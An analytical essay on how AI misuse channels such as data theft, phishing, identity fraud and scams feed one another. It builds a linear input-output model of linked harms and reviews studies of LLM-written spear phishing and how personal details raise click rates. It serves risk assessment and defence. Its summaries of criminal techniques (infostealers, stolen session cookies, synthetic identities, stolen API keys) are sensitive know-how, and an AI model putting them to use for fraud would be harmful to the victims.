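# How different kinds of AI misuse reinforce each other, and whether separate risk scores miss it

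## How one kind of AI misuse can feed another

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. Much of the misuse that police and researchers report is for fraud and cybercrime. Criminals use chatbots to write deceptive messages, voice and image generators to pose as other people, and coding tools to help them break into computers. What a criminal gets from one crime is often what he or someone else needs for the next, but people who assess these dangers often take them one at a time and ask, say, how much better a scammer writes with a chatbot than without one.

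In an invented case, a thief breaks into an online furniture shop's customer database and copies names, email addresses and recent orders. He gives the records to a language model, which writes each customer a short note about the sofa or lamp they had bought, with a link for sorting out a delivery problem. One customer follows the link to an imitation of the shop's website and types in her email password. The thief uses her email to get into her bank account and transfers €4,000 to an account that another bank opened for a customer who does not exist. A week later, he spends €1,000 of the money on access to a second shop's database.

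Each kind of harmful use in this story, such as data theft, is a misuse channel. Another is phishing, which means tricking people by message into giving up secrets or money. Spear phishing uses a message written for one particular person. Account takeover means gaining control of someone else's account. The thief took over an email account first and then a bank account. The nonexistent customer is a synthetic identity, an invented person built from real and made-up details. To open an account in that name, the thief had to get past the bank's identity verification, the checks a bank or platform uses to confirm who a customer is (bankers say "know your customer", or KYC).

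A link exists when the output of one channel becomes an input to another. In this case, the order records from the data theft are used in phishing, and the €1,000 from the emptied bank account goes toward further data theft.

Instead of sending the message, the thief could have used an infostealer, a malicious program that secretly copies information from a victim's device. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Information stealers* lists passwords, saved card details, chat logs, secret keys and session cookies among the things it can take. A session cookie is the small file by which a website recognises someone who has already logged in. According to *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, criminals want these cookies because anyone with a copy can use it to get into the account, and they often stay valid for a long time, even when nobody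 is using the service. The file of stolen data is called an infostealer log, or a "stealer log" in *Stealer logs*, an article by Namibia's computer-security response team, NAM-CSIRT. One log can supply several channels at once. The victim's bank login can go to one buyer and her work login to another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *The silent heist* (2024) reports that the sale of a work login can lead to ransomware or email fraud against the employer.

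### What can pass from one channel to another

At least six things can make the crossing:

- Data: order records from a hacked shop give a scammer the details that make a message believable.
- Identities: a synthetic identity that has passed a bank's checks gives a scammer somewhere to receive his victims' money.
- Money: the takings from a romance scam pay the monthly rent on an infostealer.
- AI access: a thief copies an API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid service such as an AI model at its owner's expense, and runs his scam conversations on the owner's bill.
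- Tools: a programmer who wrote malware for his own break-ins rents it to people who could not have written it.
- Public trust: after enough fake calls from "the bank", customers hang up on the real fraud department when it rings to warn them.

These do not all behave alike. A thief can sell a stolen database more than once but can spend €1,000 only once. AI access falls in between. A stolen access key stops working when its owner cancels it, but someone who has already used it to train a second model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation, keeps the second model. Trust is different because nobody steals or sells it, and it isn't obvious whether losing it helps or hinders further misuse. People who no longer believe their bank may miss a real warning, but they may also ignore the next scam.

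### Sums, chains and loops

Suppose one gang clones voices to cheat grandparents and another, unconnected gang sends fake invoices to builders. If the police arrest the first gang, the second carries on as before. Because neither scheme affects the other, an assessor who scores them separately and adds the scores gets the right total.

A chain is a series of steps that runs in one direction and ends in a loss. The thief uses the furniture shop's records to write the message, the message to get the password, and the password to take the €4,000. The steps depend on one another, so if a bank blocks the last transfer, the thief gains nothing from the earlier ones. A chain also uses up what it starts with. Once the thief has written to every customer in the database, he needs a new database from somewhere else to continue.

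A feedback loop is a series of links that returns to the channel where it began and enlarges it. The invented case is a loop only because the thief spends the final €1,000 on a second database. If he had spent it on a car, the same crimes would have been a chain. He must also have been unable to afford the database without the stolen money, since a criminal with plenty of savings would commit the next breach anyway. This makes loops hard to demonstrate, because evidence that a gang spent stolen money on more crime does not by itself show that the money made more crime possible.

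Of the three patterns, only the loop can sustain its own growth, because the result of each round supplies the next. Whether it grows depends on the loop gain, the combined strength of the links around the loop. If each round leads to a smaller one, the loop adds some harm and then dies out. Growth also depends on outside limits, such as how many victims still have money to steal. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses an earlier model of how criminals adopt technology, in which a new scheme meets bottlenecks, then defenders, and finally saturation, as too many criminals compete for the same resources.

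When other reports describe a "loop", they may not mean a feedback loop. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), fraudsters sell stolen data on to other criminals "in a vicious loop where targets are relentlessly re-victimised". This is a serious harm, and an assessor who counts only the first fraud will miss most of it. But if ten buyers each use the same file to cheat the same woman, the result is ten chains with a common start. The frauds form a feedback loop only if they bring in fresh data, or money that pays for more data theft.

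### The trade before AI

Criminals were passing data, accounts and services to one another long before they had language models, but they had once worked more independently. According to Hughes and colleagues, a small number of skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s built their own tools and broke into systems themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an early spammer who also ran the whole business alone, gathering addresses, building the online shop, storing the goods and dealing with customers.

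Different criminals then took on different parts of the work. *Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, by Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, analyzed seven months of data and more than 13 million messages from a large illegal market where sellers advertised stolen card numbers in public chat channels. *A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market* (Hutchings and Holt, 2015) examined the products and services offered in 13 English- and Russian-language forums. Meanwhile, sellers of criminal software had learned that their customers struggled to use it. They found it more profitable to run the software themselves and charge for the result, which Hughes and colleagues and many others call cybercrime-as-a-service. Infostealers are now sold this way by monthly subscription, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes suits beginners with little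 technical skill.

Thomas and colleagues describe something close to a feedback loop in an example that involves no AI and dates from before chatbots could write a passable scam letter. A spammer who wants to sell imitation designer handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a specialist. The specialist has in turn paid for disguised internet connections, workers to solve the puzzles meant to keep out bots, and foreign SIM cards to receive the confirmation codes. The handbag buyers' money pays for all of it. Thomas and colleagues call the handbag business a profit center, where victims' money enters the criminal economy, and the account seller a support center, which earns fees from other criminals. They argue that the buyers unknowingly finance infrastructure that then serves a far wider range of crime.

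It was less clear how much cybercrime worked this way. Thomas and colleagues found that almost everything was for sale but left open whether criminals in general were buying. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, says only that bought services might lower the barriers for newcomers and drive growth in crime, and notes that the phenomenon as a whole was poorly understood.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected about 373,000 posts and comments written between 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web discussion forum. They sorted the communities into six stages, from hacking skills and stolen data through forged identities to money laundering. Of 50,761 user accounts, 71.6% took part in only one stage. The overlap was especially small between forgers and people who discussed attacks on banks, with 298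 accounts active in both groups compared with about 1,600 expected by chance. However, 89 accounts were active in all three late stages and at least one early stage.

If that is typical, the thief in the invented case is unusual because he does everything himself, and most links would depend on sales between strangers. A loop could still form, since a fraudster's payment for one database may help a data thief steal another. But each sale costs something and can go wrong, and no participant sees the whole loop. The figures probably overstate the separation somewhat, because one person can hold several accounts and Sundriyal and colleagues left out the channels attached to marketplaces, where much of the buying and selling happens.

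### How far AI strengthens the links

These links existed before AI, so the important question is how much AI strengthens them. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has helped some kinds of cybercrime more than others. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and found little sign that AI had helped unskilled people become capable hackers. Those people still did better with ready-made scripts. AI had made more difference to outreach emails, social-media bots and some romance scams, which were already highly automated. They conclude that AI is intensifying the underground's existing service economy without breaking it up. Their paper dates from March 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

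On Dread, too, interest in AI is concentrated in hacking. Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, yet they make up only 0.3% of everything that Sundriyal and colleagues collected. Of the 1,102 mentions, 682 come from the hacking community, three from the community on attacking banks and five from the one on laundering. People can use a tool without writing about it, so these counts are weak evidence about use. But they raise a difficulty for any claim about loops, because a loop moves no faster than its slowest step. If criminals have trouble turning captured logins into spendable money, better phishing mostly gives them more logins that they cannot use. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, administration and customer management as the dull work that a criminal business has to automate before it can grow.

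Tests of what models will tell a criminal measure only part of the help they can give. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that models gave limited actionable information in extended conversations about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. But a model that teaches a scammer little can still save a lot of labour, for example by writing ten thousand personal letters overnight, which takes no secret knowledge. Europol reports that fraud centres now use voice chatbots to sift potential victims in bulk before a human operator takes over.

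Two claims follow from this, and they need separate testing. One is that feedback loops between misuse channels noticeably increase total harm, because criminals who use AI put the data, money or AI access from one crime back into the channel it came from.

The other claim is that separate scoring, which assesses each capability or channel with the others held fixed, understates the harm. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks one by one, while noting that some of the categories overlap. Separate scores could understate the harm even if no feedback loop forms. Suppose AI doubles the number of people who fall for a phishing message and also doubles the share of captured logins that criminals turn into money. An assessor who tests either change alone would find that losses double, but the two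 together quadruple them. However, an expert who rates the danger of phishing may already be counting the bank thefts that follow, in which case a further allowance for links between risks would count the same losses twice.

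## A mathematical model of linked misuse

A small model can show when each claim holds. It treats the harm in a misuse channel as the sum of two parts. The base amount is the harm criminals would cause in that channel if no other channel supplied them. The rest comes from the channels that do supply them, in proportion to the harm in each. If the link from data theft to identity fraud has a strength of 0.5, every 100 units of harm from data theft lead to 50 more units of harm from identity fraud. Every channel must use the same unit, such as a million dollars of losses a year.

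For all channels at once, the model is

x = b + Ax

Here x is the list of harm in each channel, b is the list of base amounts, and A is a table of link strengths, with a row for each channel that receives something and a column for each channel that supplies it. Harm appears on both sides because the channels depend on one another. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix, which does the job for tables that the number 1 does in ordinary arithmetic. The same answer comes from adding up rounds, b + Ab + A²b and so on: the base harm, then the harm it leads to, then the harm that this leads to in turn.

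The harm summed over all rounds is finite only if the rounds eventually shrink. Whether they shrink depends on the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which harm changes from one round to the next in the long run. When it is below 1, each channel settles at a fixed level. In a loop where it reaches 1, harm grows without limit and the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer.

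Economists have long used equations of this form. Wassily Leontief received the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for a model of how a change in one industry affects the others. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001) adapted it to failures in critical infrastructure and treated the linear version as a first approximation. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes how a disruption in oil and gas spreads to manufacturing, utilities and air transport. Its link strengths come from US government records of what each industry buys from the others.

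Criminals publish no such accounts, so anyone who applies the model to misuse has to estimate each link separately, for example through an experiment on how much more effective a phishing message becomes when it uses personal data. The basic model also gives the level at which harm settles but not how long that takes, so Haimes and colleagues needed a dynamic version to describe recovery over time.

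### A ring of three channels

The figures in this and the later worked cases are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates of real crime.

Suppose data theft leads to more identity fraud, because thieves sell the details fraudsters need to open accounts. Identity fraud leads to more scams, and scams fund data theft. Each channel has a base of 100, and each link has a strength of 0.5.

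In the first round, each channel has 100 units of harm. These lead to 50 more in the next channel, which lead to 25 more in the one after that, then 12.5, and so on. Each channel settles at 200, and the total is 600, twice what it would be without links.

The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so 100 units of data theft lead to 12.5 more after one trip around the ring. Without the link from scams back to data theft, the ring would be a chain with 100 units of data theft, 150 of identity fraud and 175 of scams, for a total of 425. Closing the loop adds 175 units, which brings the total to 600.

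Stronger links raise the total slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Strength of every link | Loop gain | Harm per channel | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 250 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

Stronger links also need to be measured more accurately. If the best estimate is 0.5, give or take 0.1, the total lies between 500 and 750. If it is 0.8, give or take 0.1, the total lies between 1,000 and 3,000.

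Real channels can belong to several loops at once, so checking each loop's gain separately isn't enough. Suppose data theft feeds both phishing and identity fraud, each of which pays for more data theft, and all four links are 0.8. Each loop has a gain of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would be safe on its own. But both loops return to data theft, so 100 units of data theft lead to 64 + 64 = 128 units after one trip around the loops, and harm grows without limit.

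Insurance researchers model cyberattacks with a related tool, the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The average number of events follows the same formula as x. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) cites earlier work in which such a model fit the clustering of publicly reported data breaches across attack types and sectors. Breaches would cluster if each one made others more likely, but they also cluster when many thieves exploit the same newly discovered software flaw, so a good fit does not establish that one breach led to the next.

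### When separate scores are right

Imagine an assessor who knows nothing about the links between channels but has good crime figures, which put the harm in each channel at 200. She concludes from tests of a new AI model that criminals will achieve 20% more with it. She scores each channel separately and predicts 240 in each, or 720 in total.

If AI raises every base from 100 to 120 and leaves the links at 0.5, she is exactly right, because 120 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 240. The crime figures she started from already include the effect of the links, since half of each 200 came from other channels. Adding an allowance for interaction between channels would count that effect twice.

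Her prediction is too low if AI also strengthens the links. A language model might search a stolen database for the records most useful for opening accounts, so that the same theft supports more identity fraud. If the bases are 120 and every link is 20% stronger, rising from 0.5 to 0.6, each channel settles at 120 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 300. The total is then 900, a rise of 50% rather than the 20% she predicted.

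Most of that gap comes from the stronger links alone, which would raise the total by 25% if the bases stayed at 100. Adding the 20% from the larger bases gives 45%, and the remaining five points arise because the stronger links also act on the larger bases. The assessor's main mistake was to leave the links out of her test.

According to the general rule in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), expected losses add up whether or not the channels are independent, provided that no loss is counted twice. But when one channel changes the losses in another, an assessor has to calculate each expected loss within the connected system rather than use figures from isolated scenarios.

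She cannot tell from crime totals alone whether she has this problem. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that governments and AI companies need to know the scale of cybercrime today before they can decide how large an increase, such as 10% or a doubling, should trigger action. In the ring, though, a baseline total of 600 can arise in two ways. Each channel could have a base of 200 and no links, or a base of 100 and links of 0.5. If AI raises bases and existing links by 20%, the total rises to 720 in the first case and 900 in the second.

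Separate scores can also fail when AI leaves the links unchanged but helps some criminals more than others. Suppose AI raises the base for data theft from 100 to 120 and leaves the bases for identity fraud and scams unchanged. With the other channels held fixed, harm rises by 20 units. In the ring it rises by 40, of which about 23 are data theft, 11 identity fraud and 6 scams. Someone assessing only data theft would miss almost half of the increase.

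### What happens when someone weakens a link

The ring starts with a total of 900 units of misuse, with bases of 120 and links of 0.6. Banks then improve their identity checks, which halves the link from data theft to identity fraud to 0.3. With 300 units of data theft, this directly prevents 0.3 × 300 = 90 units of identity fraud.

The total falls by about 198 units, from 900 to about 702, which is more than twice the direct reduction. With 90 fewer units of identity fraud, there are 54 fewer units of scams. With less scam money, there are about 32 fewer units of data theft, which slightly reduces identity fraud again, and so on.

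Of the 108 units of indirect saving, about 86 come from the first trip around the ring. Only about 21 depend on harm returning to where it began. A bank deciding whether better checks are worth the money would therefore learn a lot from studying the next two steps, even if it could not prove that the loop closed. *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems* (Jiang and Haimes, 2004) found a similar benefit for infrastructure, where good risk management can significantly reduce derivative losses that may be much larger than the initial loss.

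The calculation assumes that criminals don't replace what they lose to the new checks. If they replace half of it, perhaps by using a bank with weaker checks, the link falls only to 0.45. The total is then about 795, a reduction of 105 units instead of 198.

### Chains and shared causes

Some of the largest errors can occur without a feedback loop. Suppose a fraud has three steps: the victim replies to a message, then gives up a password, and the bank lets the transfer through. If each step succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce eight losses (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If AI doubles each step's success rate to 40%, 1,000 attempts produce 64 losses, eight times as many.

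Someone who tested each improvement alone would find 16 losses each time, eight more than before. Adding these three increases to the original eight losses would give 32, half the true number. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, similarly argue that current AI testing often assesses components independently and so misses effects that compound between them.

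But the eightfold rise requires AI to help at every step. If AI doesn't help with the bank transfer, losses rise fourfold, to 32. If banks respond by making transfers harder, and the success rate falls from 20% to 5%, losses return to eight despite the improvements in the first two steps. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time also cannot double its success rate.

Shared causes create a different problem, because they make bad years more likely to coincide. Suppose identity fraud and scams each have a 10% chance of a bad year, and a bad year in either costs 100 units. If the two are independent, both are bad in 1% of years. Now suppose both depend on an identity-checking service that most banks use and that criminals sometimes learn to fool. In the extreme case, the bad years always coincide, and both are bad in 10% of years.

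The average loss is 20 units a year in both cases, so an assessor who reports only averages will see no difference. But a fund that can pay out 100 units in a year would run short ten times as often when the misuses are linked. If a double bad year overwhelms the staff who freeze stolen money, each fraud may also cost more than it would have alone, which would raise the average too.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how AI could make such coincidences more common. Many organisations may rely on the same model, or on several models with similar training data, and so fail at the same time even if no failure causes another. An analyst who mistook this for a chain might advise cutting a link that does not exist, when the organisations need to use more varied systems.

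### Compound and cascading hazards

Climate hazard researchers face many of the same patterns. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, reviewed recent reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found at least a dozen terms for complicated risks but no consistent framework. They proposed three words for how risks combine. Risks aggregate when they are independent but occur at the same time by chance, such as a wildfire and an earthquake. Risks compound when they interact, in one direction or both. Risks cascade when one triggers several others.

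In AI misuse, the two unconnected gangs whose harms simply add up are an aggregate. A theft that supplies several kinds of fraud is a cascade, and a feedback loop is a compound interaction that runs both ways.

Simpson and colleagues also sort assessments by how much they include. The simplest considers one driver of each kind, such as one hazard and one source of vulnerability. A fuller assessment includes several interacting drivers of the same risk, and the fullest also includes interactions between risks. They warn that assessors who assess each risk separately can underestimate both the individual risks and the overall risk.

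In their account of Europe's 2018 heatwave, heat buckled railway lines while low water restricted shipping, which could otherwise have carried some of the freight. Someone who studied only the effect of heat on rails would have overestimated how easily Europe could cope. Similarly, a bank that plans to phone customers when it sees a suspicious email is less protected than it thinks if criminals can also imitate the bank by phone.

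Interactions can reduce harm too. In the same summer, southern Europe had more rain than usual while the north and centre had a drought. Good harvests in the south partly made up for the losses elsewhere and prevented larger jumps in food prices. Haimes and colleagues report a similar effect in the American oil industry after hurricanes Katrina and Rita, when refineries that depended less on the Gulf could draw crude from other regions.

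Simpson and colleagues treat responses as part of the risk because responses can also cause problems. During Cape Town's 2015–2018 drought, wealthy residents invested in private water supplies, which threatened the city's income from selling water. Similarly, if banks responded to identity fraud by collecting more documents from every customer, the checks might weaken one link while making the banks' records a more valuable target for data thieves. In the model, one number in A would fall and another would rise, so the total could rise or fall.

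Unlike droughts and other weather hazards, criminals can adapt to the measures taken against them. For example, when a bank closes a scammer's account, the scammer can open one elsewhere.

### Reasons the total may be too high

In most of the examples so far, separate scores were too low. Other mistakes make the total too high, and the most common is double counting. Suppose a thief uses stolen records to open an account in a woman's name and then tricks her into sending $100 to it. One agency records the $100 as a cost of the data breach, another as identity fraud and a third as a scam. Anyone who adds the three figures gets $300 for a $100 loss, and doubling that total to allow for links gives $600.

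Researchers who estimate the cost of cybercrime know this problem well. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) cites an earlier estimate that cybercrime by serious and organised groups cost up to A$937 million in 2016–17. It calls the figure conservative because of efforts to exclude costs that belonged to other crime categories. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, examines each main category separately and distinguishes direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs.

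The linear model can also double-count losses. If the 200 units for data theft cover only the cost of informing customers and repairing systems, they are separate from the fraud that follows. If they include that fraud, the ring counts it twice. The money that scammers pay to data thieves isn't a new loss either, because the scam victims have already lost it. That money adds harm only by making further thefts possible.

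Criminals also have limited time. A group that moves ten people from fake invoices to romance scams may increase romance scam losses and reduce invoice fraud losses. Someone assessing only romance scams would see a large rise and might attribute it to AI, even though total losses barely changed. The table A could represent this with a negative link, but anyone who studied only the channel that grew would have no reason to include one.

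In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue that making crime easier can even reduce the amount criminals take. They compare phishing to fishing in open waters. Phishers can reach only a limited amount of money. Money that one phisher takes is no longer there for the rest, and the victim becomes more careful with what is left. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so people keep joining until an hour of phishing pays no more than an hour of whatever else they could do.

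Lower costs can either raise or reduce the total that phishers take, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose an hour of phishing brings in $100 when almost nobody does it, and $1 less for every thousand hours that phishers put in each day. If an hour costs them $80, including the wages they give up, they stop at 20,000 hours a day and take $1.6 million. If a new tool halves the cost to $40, they put in 60,000 hours and take $2.4 million. If the cost halves again to $20, they put in 80,000 hours but take only $1.6 million, because the extra phishing has reduced what each hour brings in to $20.

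Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was already past its peak, so making it easier would lower total losses. They took the growing volume of phishing as evidence of failure. Their argument is a useful warning against judging harm by the number of messages, but it applies only partly to AI. Their pool excludes people too careful to fall for a phishing message. If AI writes messages that fool some of those people, it puts more money within phishers' reach as well as lowering the cost of each attempt. The $1.6 million also excludes the time everyone else spends deleting messages and repairing accounts.

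A limited supply of victims can also stop a loop. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) treats an attack that spreads between companies like an epidemic, which slows as fewer companies remain susceptible. Suppose a misuse loop starts with a gain of 1.2, and the gain falls in proportion to the number of people who can still lose money. Once a sixth of them are too poor or too wary to lose more, the gain falls to 1 and growth stops, whereas the linear model would predict growth forever. Defenders have a similar effect if they respond more strongly as losses rise, for example by freezing transfers they used to allow.

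### Could small harms add up to a collapse?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of linked harms to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Discussion of such risks from AI has mostly concerned a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative alternative, in which smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

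The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-made falsehoods have damaged public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely and automation has removed many jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash. Governments cannot organise a response, partly because so many people no longer believe what they hear, and wars follow. Kasirzadeh argues that no single AI application would have looked like a threat to humanity.

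The linear model cannot produce such a collapse while its loop gain stays below 1. The strength of its links does not change with the amount of harm, so a slightly larger shock always causes a slightly larger loss. An accumulative collapse requires links that strengthen as harm builds up.

A small change to the equation shows how that could happen. If there is a single pool of harm, x, and the share that leads to further harm is x ÷ 500, then the share doubles when harm doubles, and the equation becomes x = b + x²/500. With a base of 100, harm settles at about 138. With a base of 120 it settles at 200, and with 125 at 250. With 126, it never settles. These figures are also invented, but they show how harm can settle after a 25% increase in the base and yet grow without limit after a 26% increase.

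The breakdown depends entirely on the assumption that more harm means stronger links. This seems reasonable if fraud makes people trust one another less, and this makes every later emergency harder to manage. But if fraud leads people to improve their security, the links weaken and there may be no threshold. Kasirzadeh describes how the first effect could happen but does not estimate which is larger.

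The paper considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since those economies and supply chains largely recovered.

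Critics might also say that the accumulative account is too complicated to use, because nobody could track so many small effects or predict where they lead. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulation to find early warning signs. But she acknowledges that modeling these changing feedbacks, and checking the models against history and experiments, remains a major challenge. Until someone does this, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

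Hacker and colleagues add that simple linear models of cause and effect cannot explain how harm spreads through complex systems. This is a strong objection to using x = b + Ax to forecast the effects of AI misuse over ten years. It matters less for estimating the effect of a modest change from a known starting point, such as a bank tightening its identity checks, where a first approximation may be good enough.

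Even then, researchers have to measure the links. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses how hard this is for the gradual effects of chatbots on their users. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The order of events does not show which explanation is right, and repeated use is not harmful in itself. Misuse channels pose the same difficulty. If data theft and scams both rise in the same year, stolen data may have helped the scammers, scam money may have paid the thieves, or the same new AI model may have helped both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing, such as whether a phishing message contains personal details, and measure what else changes.

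## Experiments on personal data and phishing

The experiments in this section use personal details that were already public or that participants supplied. Researchers could measure how much stolen data helps phishing by sending a message to two similar groups, with stolen personal details included for only one group, and comparing how many people in each fell for it. None of these experiments does that, because it would mean using stolen records against the people they were stolen from.

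### Do personal details bring more clicks?

Early work showed mainly that personalised messages had become cheap. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) put the cost of an email at under a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4, but didn't send any to their targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested emails on 101 people, who had been recruited around universities with a $5 gift card and told to expect targeted marketing. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote an individual email. Of those who received a fully automated message, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of a control group who received an adapted spam email. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

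The personal details probably don't explain the whole difference. Emails from human experts also got 54%, and the experts had written a single email for everyone in their group, inviting students of any background to apply for research work. Knowing that the recipients were students or researchers seems to have been enough to reach that rate. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from individual details.

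In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. They found public information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, small language models on the researchers' own hardware read up to five web pages per person, wrote a profile and used it to write an email, such as a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. A senior researcher wrote another 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes researching each recipient and two minutes writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by AI.

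Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.7% of recipients for generic AI-written emails to 10.0% for personalised ones. Human-written emails got clicks from 4.1% of recipients when generic and 24.2% when personalised.

That comparison mixes different kinds of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who clicked on them somewhat less often than staff with public information did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 led to a click, or 5.9%. Of the 3,177 AI-personalised emails that arrived, 330 led to a click, or 10.4% (the published 10.0% is a share of emails sent). On this fairer comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Since the comparison group produced only 32 clicks, the true factor could plausibly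 be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5.

Personal details may not explain all of that either, because the personalised emails also used a different pretext from the generic ones. Someone who deletes every password-reset notice might still open a generic conference invitation. The same invitations without the personal details would have been a better control.

Other features of the study probably kept the click rates down. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were far weaker than those now available. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. But the university let the emails bypass its spam filter, which a criminal can't usually arrange. The bypass may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 attack emails when the researchers tested it.

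Without personal information, the AI's email did no better than the human one, so a test of writing ability alone would have shown no uplift. The advantage appeared when the models had information about each recipient. Separate risk scores can miss this kind of interaction, although the data in this case came from the open web and was not stolen.

### When more detail helps and when it backfires

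If personal data makes phishing work, more data should make it work better. Czybik and colleagues divided the staff into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles and found something close to the opposite. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails, with the two generic emails combined:

| Length of profile | AI-personalised email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
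| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Personalisation made almost no difference for the people with the most public information. They don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, although the click rates for generic emails are each based on only 10 or 12 clicks.

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off topic until the emails contained little that the recipient would recognise. But the differences they measured are small, with the median email reusing 17% of a long profile and 18% of a shorter one. Another possible explanation is that prominent academics receive so many conference invitations that one more doesn't interest them. Whatever the reason, having twice as much stolen personal data would not necessarily make it twice as useful to a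 thief.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the amount of detail more directly by varying it for the same person. They recruited 180 US workers, who typed in their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote up to eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers rated how convincing each message was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. This gave 1,436 ratings:

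| Details given to the model | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Coworker and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Convincingness rose by an average of 2.40 points per level, and the odds of a stated click rose by 28%. An increase of that size would raise a 32% chance of clicking to about 38%. The evidence for an effect on stated clicks is strongest at the top level, because the two middle levels did not differ clearly from the lowest.

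The coworker's name may have been the most effective detail. Participants said they would open 47% of the messages in which a named sender mentioned the coworker, compared with 31% of those from a department or organisation. But every message that mentioned a coworker also contained the most other detail, so the study can't separate the two effects.

Wrong details made people suspicious. When participants explained their judgements, a third of their comments about personal details were negative, usually because something didn't match their job. One message mentioned lesson plans to a worker who doesn't make any, and another referred to an events team that didn't exist. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so many of these mistakes probably came from the model's embellishments, and a thief working from a five-year-old database would introduce more.

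Among people who would not open the link, those who saw more detailed messages were also less likely to report them. Reports fell from 37% of these responses at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while deletions rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave this way at work, personal details could help a phishing campaign even when the recipient isn't fooled, because the security team would hear about it later.

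### Survey answers and real clicks

Francia and colleagues told participants in advance that every message was simulated phishing, so their survey cannot show how many people a message would deceive. Participants still said they would open the link in 37% of cases, so many of them were probably answering a different question, such as whether the message might have fooled them on a busy day. They also saw no genuine emails to tell apart from the fakes and had no option to ignore a message, as many people do with unwanted email.

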